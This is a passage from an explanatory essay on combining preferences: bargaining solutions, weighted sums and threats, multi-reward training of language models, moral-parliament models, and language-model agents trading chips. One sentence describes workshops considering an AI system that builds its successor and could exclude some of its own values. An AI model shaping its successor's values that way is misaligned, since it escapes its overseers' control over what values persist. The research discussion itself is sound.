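Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change the preferences it describes. If the developer doubles party 2's rewards, the policies earn (10, 2), (6, 8) and (4.5, 9). The sums are now 12, 14 and 13.5, the products are 20, 48 and 40.5, and the lower rewards are 2, 6 and 4.5. All three rules now pick Q, but only the Nash solution picked it before. Doubling one party's rewards doubles every product, so the order of the products stays the same.

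Adding a constant to a party's rewards doesn't affect the Nash solution either, as long as the developer adds it to the disagreement point too. If party 2's rewards all rise by 10 and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0), the products become 110, 84 and 65.25, and the rule switches to P.

Differences in scale cause practical problems when a developer adds up rewards from different sources. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a score between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's confidence on a different scale. When the researchers added the raw numbers, the confidence measure had roughly ten times as much influence on training as the score, which had almost no effect.

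### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The main theoretical case for adding rewards comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each party judges lotteries by expected reward, and the system does the same with its own reward function. Suppose also that they all assign the same probabilities to events, and that the system is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the parties are. Harsanyi proved that the system's reward must then be a weighted sum of the parties' rewards, plus a constant. If the system also prefers whatever all the parties prefer, the weights can all be zero or positive.

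Critch's paper includes a version for policies. If the system can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected rewards it can achieve form a shape with no dents. If a point on the edge is one where neither party can gain unless the other loses, a straight line can touch the shape there without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum of expected rewards.

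The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. R has the highest weighted sum if party 1 has less than ¼ of the total weight, Q if it has between ¼ and 3/7, and P if it has more. Each rule's choice in the first table therefore has the highest sum for some set of weights. The Nash solution in effect sets the weights from the parties' gains, because its choice also has the highest sum when each party's weight is one divided by its gain from that choice. At Q the gains are 6 and 4, so party 1 has 40% of the weight.

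The proof doesn't require a shared scale either, since halving a reward's weight offsets doubling the reward. But a developer who gives two parties equal weights needs a reason to think one unit of reward matters as much to one party as to the other.

One can also question the assumption that the system should judge lotteries only by expected reward. Suppose Ann or Ben, but not both, can have a benefit worth 10 to either of them. With equal weights, the weighted sum of their expected rewards is the same whether the system tosses a coin or gives the benefit to Ann. Anyone who prefers the coin toss because it is fairer has to reject that assumption.

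### Fallbacks and threats

Because the Nash solution uses gains over the disagreement point, a party can improve its share by changing what happens if talks fail.

| Disagreement point | Product for P | Product for Q | Product for R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | 24 | 20.25 | Q |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 4 | party 1 refuses | P |
| (0, 3) | party 2 refuses | 6 | 6.75 | R |
| (0, −4) | 50 | 48 | 38.25 | P |
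| (−1, −5) | 66 | 63 | 52.25 | P |

In the second row, party 1 could get a reward of 5 from a system of its own, so it needs a better offer to cooperate. In the third row, party 2 has a fallback worth 3. Many people would accept that a party with a good alternative can ask for more.

The fourth row is harder to defend. Party 1's fallback is still 0, but it has arranged for party 2 to lose four units if they don't agree. This moves the choice from Q to P, which raises party 1's reward from 6 to 10 and lowers party 2's from 4 to 1. In the last row, party 1 would also lose a unit by carrying out the threat, but the threat still works because party 2 would lose much more. If the parties can agree on lotteries, smaller threats also benefit party 1. A threat to take one unit from party 2 moves the solution from Q to a lottery with a one in twelve chance of P.

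So the rule gives parties a reason to invest in ways to harm each other, even if nobody carries out a threat. Party 2 may doubt that party 1 would give up a unit to hurt it, but the formula uses the same disagreement point whether or not the threat is credible. A designer could instead choose a disagreement point that neither party can change, such as the model's behaviour before training.

Critch warns that a party may also exaggerate its fallback to get a better offer. If party 1 claims a fallback of 7 and party 2 claims 4, no policy or lottery satisfies both. They then get nothing, even though all three policies would have been better for both.

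A weighted sum doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so threats don't change which option maximizes it. But a party might refuse that option. With equal weights, the option is P, which gives party 2 a reward of 1. If party 2 could get 2 on its own, it would do better to leave.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. Critch found that if they don't, an efficient policy has to change the weight it gives each party over time.

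In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They know about each other's beliefs and still disagree.

If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green. Alice is 90% sure it will see red and Bob is 90% sure it will see green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet. A robot with fixed weights won't follow it, because it will choose the same division whichever colour it sees, except where two divisions tie. Even if the robot breaks those ties by colour, Critch shows that at least one owner expects less than 27.

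Critch proved that, after each observation, an efficient policy for two parties must choose the action that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[*U*₂].

Here P₁(observations) is the probability, under party 1's beliefs, of everything the system has observed so far, given the system's actions. E₁[*U*₁] is the reward that party 1 would now expect. The system therefore estimates each party's reward using that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to parties that predicted the observations better.

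If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob after rescaling. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, giving each half scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3. The robot settles the bet the same way for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

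Small differences in belief can eventually give one person nearly all the control. Suppose the robot sees many cakes, and Alice thinks 60% of them will look red while Bob thinks 40% will. Each red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal weights, Alice has 92% of the weight once red cakes outnumber green ones by six.

Parties may have reason to regret this kind of agreement. Each expects to gain from the bet only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them is wrong. If red and green are equally likely, each gets an average of 15 from the bet, less than the 20 they would get from half a cake. Critch's policy is efficient by the parties' beliefs when they make the agreement, but it may not be good for them on average.

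He also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already learned whatever it can from that. In a real negotiation, Bob may have evidence that Alice lacks, and she might give up some control in exchange for it. Parties might also misreport their beliefs to get a better deal.

### Ranking policies by volume

When units are arbitrary, another option is to use only each party's ranking of the policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers a system that acts repeatedly in an environment that changes in response. An observer can infer someone's reward function from their behavior, but not its scale.

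Ordinary voting rules need a finite list of options, but a system that can randomise has infinitely many policies. Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A party's score for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume occupied by policies she likes no better. If she prefers a policy to those in 70% of the volume, it scores 0.7, whatever the scale of her rewards.

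The *proportional veto core* uses these volumes to give every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 60% of the parties can block a policy if all its members prefer the same 40% of policies to it. A single party out of ten can block any policy that is worse for her than 90% of the others. Some policy always survives, and to find one, the algorithm lets each of the *n* parties in turn remove the part she likes least, equal to about 1/*n* of the original volume. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

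*Quantile fairness* means making the lowest score among the parties as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the policy at the solid's centre of gravity gives every party a score of at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, however many parties there are.

A small example shows why one can't guarantee much more. Suppose there are three actions and each of three parties dislikes a different one. Any policy must take at least one of these actions at least a third of the time. Policies that take that action more than a third of the time fill (2/3)² = 4/9 of the space, so the party who dislikes it gives the chosen policy a score of at most 44%. With more parties, each disliking a different action, the limit falls towards 37%. Many problems allow much better scores, so the algorithm searches for the highest score that a policy can get from every party.

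Some voting rules are hard to compute in this setting:

| Rule | What it picks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no coalition can block | Fast, given a way to estimate volumes |
| Quantile fairness | The policy with the highest minimum score | Fast, given a way to estimate volumes |
| Plurality | The policy that is ideal for the most parties | NP-hard, even to approximate well |
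| Approval | The policy that scores above a threshold with the most parties | Easy for thresholds up to 1/*e*, NP-hard above 7/8 |
| Borda count | The policy with the highest total score | Unknown, but probably hard |

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems where nobody has found any. With 100 parties, no fast method for plurality can guarantee much more than a tenth of the best possible number of votes, unless fast methods exist for all those problems. Moderate cases are still manageable, and the researchers found approval and Borda winners with standard optimisation software.

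The paper compared the rules on a simulated inspector who could check one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five parties cared about a different warehouse, and the sizes of their penalties varied widely. The results below are scaled so that each party's worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. A lower Gini index means a more equal outcome.

| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of the parties' results |
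|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Max-min | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The sum did badly because it almost ignored one party. But the researchers applied the sum and max-min to the raw penalties, then judged the results after removing the differences in scale. A developer could rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't test the Nash solution, which the different scales wouldn't have affected either.

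A drawback of using volume is that the result depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose one party wants action A and another wants B. The quantile-fair policy takes each action half the time. If the designer splits B into two identical actions, the space of policies changes shape, and A's share falls to 29%. Paraphrases can have a similar effect on a reward model.

### Training language models on several rewards

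Many developers train language models with *GRPO*, a method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them. With several rewards, it adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the spread. Training then makes the responses with above-average totals more likely. *GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward within the group before adding them, which removes differences in units. It also prevented a collapse that occurred when a model was trained on mathematics with GRPO.

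Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't guarantee that training will improve them equally. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small language models to give accurate, clear and concise mathematical answers, with each reward between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 53.5% of answers correct after training on accuracy alone, but only 35.9% after training on the sum of all three rewards.

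They explain this with a rule about small training steps. A reward rises if responses with higher totals tend to score higher on it, and falls if they tend to score lower. Suppose a model gives long correct answers that score 1 for accuracy and 0 for the other two aims, and short wrong answers that score 0 for accuracy and 1 for each of the others. The wrong answers total 2 and the correct ones total 1, so training on the sum makes the model less accurate.

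Summing rewards can also count one aim twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that rewards that tend to rise and fall together strengthen each other's influence on the total. For example, adding a second measure of brevity would make brevity matter more, even if each measure's weight stayed the same.

In a test of summaries, Lu and Jiang found that the average summary fell from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4. The summaries became more faithful to the source, but coverage of its content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The explanation about small steps doesn't account for this collapse, because low coverage coincided with a high total on only about 2% of prompts.

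One study compared ten methods of combining rewards on three models, including the plain sum and Nash-MTL, which treats each training step as a bargain between the rewards. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another reward improved. Eighteen of those runs used two versions of Qwen2.5, and the other used the plain sum on Qwen3-1.7B. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

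Lu and Jiang's method raises the weight of a reward that is improving too little during training. In its strongest setting, it gave accuracy 74% of the total weight. Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of correct answers rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. A developer who valued the three aims equally would not count this as an improvement, since accuracy rose by less than 0.08 and conciseness fell by 0.10. Accuracy may be lower under the plain sum partly because the developer set equal weights without valuing the aims equally.

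Researchers have also trained models on the product of several rewards. *GTAlign* (2025) scored each response by its benefit to the user and to the model, and compared a weighted sum of the two scores with a Cobb–Douglas formula, which raises each score to a power and multiplies the results. The product gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. The size of such a gain depends on the measure of welfare, because a measure that gives higher scores to balanced benefits favours the product from the start.

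Max-min training is harder when the rewards have to be estimated. It fits a separate reward model to each group's labels, then improves the result for whichever group has the lowest estimated reward. A small group provides few labels, so the method may optimize for a poor estimate of what that group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested this with simulated annotators. The majority wanted short film reviews, and the minority mostly wanted positive ones. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 with the minority.

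| Minority's share of annotators | Max-min with separate reward models | Max-min with shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

In the version with shared features, the reward models learn from everyone's labels what the groups have in common. This helped because both groups liked brevity. On mathematics problems, sharing features helped when the minority was 10% or less, but separate reward models did better when it was 15% or 20%. Sharing features is therefore most useful when one group has provided very little data.

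Developers can also set minimum standards instead of choosing weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) improves performance on one main aim while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, and its 1.3-billion-parameter models achieved higher rewards than the alternatives. Developers may find it easier to decide how much harmlessness is enough than how much it is worth.

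*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights on the objectives but changes the training steps, because a step that improves the weighted total may not improve every objective, even when another step would. The paper reports better trade-offs on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

### Why a fixed sum cannot cycle

A fixed weighted sum gives each policy one number, so its ranking can't form a cycle, just as a reward model's scores can't. A system that changes policy only when the sum rises can never return to an earlier policy. Such a system would have rejected the first trade in the committee of Rosa, Sam and Tess, because that trade lowered the total from 24 to 22. Max-min and the Nash product also give each policy one number, so they can't cycle either as long as the scales and the disagreement point stay fixed.

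If the developer keeps raising the weight of whichever party is worse off, the system can alternate between two policies without settling. In the example with party 2's rewards doubled, equal weights lead to Q, which earns 6 for party 1 and 8 for party 2. Party 1 is worse off, so its weight rises until the system switches to P, which earns 10 and 2. Party 2 is now worse off, so its weight rises until the system switches back. A mix of 20% P and 80% Q would give each party an average of 6.8, the best result for max-min.

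Rescaling rewards within each group of responses can even bring back a majority cycle. Suppose three rewards score three responses like this:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The sum of the rewards ranks the three responses A, B, C. Suppose training uses GDPO's rescaling and compares only two responses at a time. Each reward then gives the better response a fixed positive score and the worse one the negative of that score, however large the difference was, so each reward has one vote. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. If all three responses are in the same group, they tie.

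In practice groups are usually larger than two, and the scale then depends on all the responses in the group. The ranking of two responses can still change when the model produces different alternatives. GRPO doesn't have this problem, because it adds the raw rewards before comparing responses, so the ranking of two responses depends only on their totals. *BalCapRL* (2026) criticises GRPO for this, because it treats two responses with the same total alike even if one is balanced and the other is not.

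A weighted sum gives this consistency only if the developer chooses the weights in advance and keeps each reward's scale fixed across comparisons. The parties also have to report their rewards honestly. In the first example, party 2 could double its reported rewards, which would move the choice from P to Q and raise its true reward from 1 to 4.

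## A parliament of moral theories

The conflicting parties can also be moral theories in one person's mind. Someone may find two theories plausible even though they disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Her *credence* in a theory is the probability she assigns to it being right. She has to make one decision, so she needs an aggregation rule for theories.

She could follow the theory she finds most credible and ignore the rest. The main alternative is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. Each theory scores every option, and she picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average score. This is a weighted sum like the one in the previous section, and it has the same problem with scales. If one theory forbids pork absolutely and another counts it as a small loss of welfare, there is no agreed way to put both on one scale. The rule can also be *fanatical*, meaning that a theory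 she barely believes determines her choice. A theory with 1% credence outweighs a rival with 99% whenever its stakes are more than 99 times as large.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested another approach, which he was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

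Bostrom added the condition that the delegates mistakenly believe a lottery settles each vote, so that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. The option with the most votes actually always wins. Without the false belief, a bloc with 51% of the seats would have no reason to bargain with anyone.

### What ten delegates can buy

In Bostrom's example, a person gives 10% credence to utilitarianism, under which she should maximise everyone's welfare, and 90% to egoism, under which she should pursue her own. He expected her parliament to have her act mostly selfishly but donate some of her income to research on existential risks. The invented stakes below show how the small utilitarian party could secure that donation. Each number is what winning an issue is worth to a party, on that party's own scale.

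| Issue | 10 utilitarian delegates | 90 egoist delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Donate a tenth of her income | 10, for | 1, against |
| Give up her weekends to volunteer | 1, for | 10, against |

Suppose the utilitarians agree to vote against giving up the weekends, and in return 50 egoists vote for the donation. The utilitarians think the chance of the donation passing has risen from 10% to 60%, which is worth 5 to them, and that they have given up only 0.1 on the weekends. The egoists think they have gained 1 on the weekends and lost 0.5 on the donation. The donation passes by 60 votes to 40.

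The egoists agreed only because they were deceived. They would have won both votes by 90 to 10, so they made a concession to remove a risk that didn't exist.

The deception can also hurt the utilitarians. If only 30 egoists had switched, both sides would still have expected to gain, but the donation would have failed by 60 votes to 40. If the two sides maximise the product of their gains over the no-deal lottery, about 50 egoists switch. If they also weight the gains by credence, only about 11 switch, and the donation fails. The delegates can avoid the majority threshold by all voting for a compromise, such as donating 2% of her income.

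*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise the proposal, includes a disagreement about that extra weight. One contributor first opposed it because the lottery already favours the more credible theory, but later accepted it because a product taken over all the delegates counts a theory once for each delegate it has.

### Newberry and Ord's voting rule

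In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) recommend *proportional chances voting*. Delegates may first trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. Each then casts one vote per motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

They give two reasons for this rule. It stops a majority from dictating every result, and it gives even a large majority a reason to compromise, because each vote for an option it strongly opposes makes that option more likely. They keep Bostrom's trick because a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost no delegate supports.

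The main example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. The table shows what each theory permits.

| Option | Human Welfare (40 delegates) | Vertebrate Welfare (30) | Animal Welfare (10) | No Pork (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | yes | no | no | no |
| Linguine with clams | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lentil curry | no | no | yes | yes |

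The theory she finds most credible favours the pork. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 50%. Newberry and Ord think that expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry, because more is at stake under the theories that count against the other dishes. They expect the parliament to choose the curry too, since no delegate strongly objects to it, but they acknowledge that the example is too loosely specified for a formal verdict.

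Bargaining over one dinner seems unlikely to produce that result. The Human Welfare delegates rank the curry last and can secure a 40% chance of pork by voting for pork, so they would not agree to make the curry certain. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates slightly prefer the linguine, and the Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer them. If the No Pork delegates, who accept either dish, vote for the curry, the count is 40 for pork, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. Kira then eats the pork, which 60 delegates consider wrong. Those 60 see no danger in splitting their votes because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome. The curry becomes more plausible if the parliament has other decisions to make, on which the curry's supporters can return a favour.

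The parliament has clearer advantages elsewhere. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is her most credible single theory, but it gets only ten of a hundred delegates. A theory also gets no extra delegates for assigning enormous importance to everything, which limits fanaticism.

Newberry and Ord accept that the parliament can be inconsistent across decisions. If three equally credible theories rank three options as the voters in the first section did, the parliament chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. They call this a major theoretical defect, but also "almost a necessary price" of avoiding fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead (2013), who showed that any way of handling uncertainty about facts is reckless with tiny chances of huge stakes, too timid about them, or intransitive. They extend this result to moral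 uncertainty by analogy, without a separate proof.

Taking decisions one at a time can also lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Kadane's three taxes are an example if the voters are equally credible theories. Two thirds of the delegates approve each tax, but all three together make things worse according to every theory. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the same fault affects following the most credible theory, the Borda count, and other methods that avoid comparing value between theories.

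A parliament that settled a lifetime of choices in one sitting would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest using common sense about when to convene it.

### Bargaining without a vote

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019 draft) replaces the vote with bargaining over the options and any lottery between them. The outcome is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the theories' gains after raising each gain to the power of the credence in that theory. This method doesn't need a shared scale for the theories, and splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the outcome.

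They proved that if there are only two options, the theories disagree about them, and failure to agree gives each theory its worse option, the result is a lottery. Each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence, regardless of how much is at stake. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves applies the model to someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Under the model, she should eat meat with 90% probability, whereas maximizing expected choiceworthiness would probably mean refraining.

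Stakes begin to matter when the theories bargain over several issues together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality, which give these scores:

| Choice | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
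|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | +10 |

If the theories bargain over each issue separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If they bargain over the two issues together, she lets two die and funds extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories. Each theory wins the issue on which it has more at stake. This result doesn't depend on whether killing matters more to one theory than extinction does to the other, because the model compares stakes only within each theory.

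Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on bundling against the model, because people cannot consider all their choices at once and any smaller bundle seems arbitrary. With a fixed scale, expected choiceworthiness gives Jenny the second answer whether or not she combines the issues. But if she rescaled each theory's scores from 0 to 1 separately for each issue, each issue would end in a tie. Expected choiceworthiness therefore avoids the problem only if the scale comes from a wider set of choices.

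### What happens if the theories disagree

Moral theories don't literally break off negotiations, so the disagreement point has no obvious meaning. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that follows each theory with a probability equal to its credence, or something external, such as doing nothing.

The choice can affect the decision, as another of their examples shows. Abdullah has to choose among four grant applications. Assume he has equal credence in two forms of utilitarianism:

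| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the last application, but including it changes the winner. Without it, the two theories' worst results are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, while the other two options score 0. With it, the worst results are −50 and 0, and cash wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst results only from options that are not Pareto-dominated, which excludes the last application. The winner under expected choiceworthiness also changes from the disease project to cash if Abdullah rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, and the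 same remedy works.

The disagreement point also determines whether a theory with little credence can dominate. Suppose a theory with 99% credence ranks option A above option B by 1 unit, and a theory with 1% credence ranks B above A. If disagreement is as bad as A on the second theory, and more than 99 units worse than B on the first, the model chooses B outright, because the first theory's delegates would lose so much from disagreement. If disagreement instead gives each theory the worse of its two options, B gets only a 1% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but not immune to it. They are not certain that fanaticism is a mistake.

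Greaves also notes a case in which the model gives no useful answer. A theory that values all outcomes equally gains nothing from any agreement, so if someone has any credence in such a theory, every product of gains is zero.

### Compromises and coin tosses

Many people who are unsure whether poverty or animal suffering matters more want to divide their donations. If each cause yields the same good per pound however much it receives, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to one cause, unless they tie. The bargaining model, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to credence. But it ranks that split equally with a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause, with the same proportions as probabilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

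Lotteries also weaken one of Newberry and Ord's arguments for the parliament, that it can choose compromises that expected choiceworthiness never would. Suppose one theory scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, a second theory scores them the other way round, and both score a compromise at 0.45. Expected choiceworthiness never picks the compromise, whatever the credences and scales. But a coin toss between A and B gives each theory an average score of 0.5, so delegates who could agree on a lottery would reject the compromise too.

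In their draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a form of expected choiceworthiness that sets each theory's scale from the pattern of its own scores.

### Whether the delegates can trade in circles

The bargaining model cannot cycle while the options and the disagreement point stay fixed, but vote trades between delegates can. If Rosa, Sam and Tess each represent an equally credible theory, their three trades still take them from 8 to 6 when the real votes are counted.

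The imaginary lottery doesn't prevent this. By the delegates' reckoning, each trade raises the two traders' expected totals by ⅓ each and lowers the third delegate's by 1⅓. After three trades, each delegate's expected total has fallen from 7⅓ to 6⅔. The loop in which four voters make a deal and then undo it also still occurs. With seven equally credible theories, every gain and loss is one seventh of what it was under majority rule, so the delegates have the same reasons to make each trade.

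These examples show that cycles and losses for everyone are possible, but they don't show that either is common. Whether they occur depends on which deals the delegates may make, which the proposal does not specify. In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom said that he wanted to rule out blackmail but had not fully worked out how, and that he had no rule for setting the agenda.

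In the discussion, one contributor sketched an argument that a parliament will have cyclic preferences across decisions if it bargains only after learning which decision it faces. The contributor had proved this for similar procedures with Ord and William MacAskill, but their proof did not quite cover the parliament. The example with A, B and C shows that such cycles can occur under Newberry and Ord's rule, because two delegates in three decide each contest and the delegates have nothing to trade.

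Another calculation tested whether bargaining is just expected choiceworthiness on a particular scale. A theory with two thirds of the credence prefers A to B and C to D, and its rival prefers the opposite. The first theory has twice as much at stake between A and B as between C and D, while the rival has twice as much at stake between C and D. If the theories are treated symmetrically, expected choiceworthiness chooses A and is indifferent between C and D. Bargaining with equal weights from the credence lottery chooses A for certain but C only a quarter of the time. The contributor assumed without proof that A is certain, but this is correct, because lowering A's chance at that point would reduce the product of the gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft proves more generally that the two methods differ, because bargaining can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its prizes and expected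 choiceworthiness never does.

The contributors did not solve a more serious problem, which is that a majority of delegates might vote to exclude the others from all future decisions. Participants in two workshops in Boston had considered this problem for an AI system that builds its successor and could leave out some of its own values. No voting system they tried reliably prevented this kind of exclusion. One contributor conjectured that delegates might agree in advance never to support such a motion, but that some would refuse if they had a chance of excluding their opponents first.

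### Two implementations

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that divides a budget among charitable projects. As the organisation's *Metanormative Methods* explains, users enter their credences in different worldviews. Under the voting methods, delegates vote on possible divisions, such as 90% for tuberculosis and 10% for cash transfers. The tool can also calculate the division with the highest expected choiceworthiness or follow the worldview in which the user has the most credence. Even when it follows a single worldview, the tool usually spreads the money across projects, because it assumes that each has diminishing returns.

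A bargaining process can instead give each worldview a proportional share of the budget and let the worldviews make deals. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop this approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They say philanthropists already use some form of it to distribute billions of dollars.

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) proposed using language models as the delegates. One model for each theory writes an answer to a moral question, and models for the other theories revise it in turn. Evaluators then score every finished answer from 0 to 1 by how well it fits each theory, and the system chooses the one with the highest credence-weighted total. The last step maximizes expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale, so any bargaining has to happen in the revisions.

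The researchers tested only the evaluators. On morally contentious scenarios, their error, measured by a loss function, was 57.3% lower than that of a model asked for a single score. But only the evaluators had seen worked examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

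## Language-model agents that negotiate with one another

The models in an automated parliament represent moral theories and have no payoffs of their own. In other experiments, language models bargain for their own payoffs, and researchers can measure which models gain.

### Similar totals from different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same trading game. Each game has three players and two, three or four colours of chips, and each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents each to everyone. For each other colour, the computer gives every player a private value between 10 cents and a dollar per chip.

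The players take turns until each has made three offers. An offer proposes trading some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, one of them is chosen at random. Each player's payoff is the increase in the value of her chips.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the others might have and makes the offer with the highest expected gain. After each response, it rules out the values that the response contradicts.

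The table gives each group's total gain as a share of the largest total that would leave nobody worse off than at the start.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o were not statistically significant, but the two made very different offers. With three colours, people's accepted offers typically gave one chip for each chip requested and earned the proposer $1.10. GPT-4o typically gave 1.6 chips for each one and earned 20 cents. Bayesian agents gave 0.9 and earned $3.20.

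Qian and colleagues report that copies of GPT-4o usually accepted one another's offers, people rejected offers more often, and Bayesian agents rejected them most often. The paper gives no acceptance rates.

A generous trader and a hard one can produce the same total gain because the price only determines how the buyer and seller divide it. Suppose a player who values blue chips at 20 cents each sells five to a player who values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. The sale creates a total gain of $3.50 at any price. If the buyer pays eight green chips, the seller gains $3 and the buyer gains 50 cents. If the buyer pays three, these gains are reversed. A generous offer doesn't reduce the total gain and is more likely to be accepted.

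GPT-4o lost value in other ways. It often committed its chips early and then couldn't take a better offer. It also proposed some trades at a loss, against its instructions.

Every group consisted of one kind of player, so these totals are weak evidence of how the agents would do against each other. GPT-4o made its concessions to copies of itself, and a harder bargainer could have kept what GPT-4o gave up. The Bayesian agents' lead may also depend on playing each other, because they accept any offer that brings a gain, however small, while people may refuse one that seems unfair. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

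The game also avoids the risk found in vote trading, because a swap between two players doesn't change the value of the third player's chips, although she may lose a chance to trade. If both traders gain, the group's total value rises, so a series of such trades cannot return to an earlier allocation or leave anyone worse off than at the start.

### Six parties and a deal that needs five

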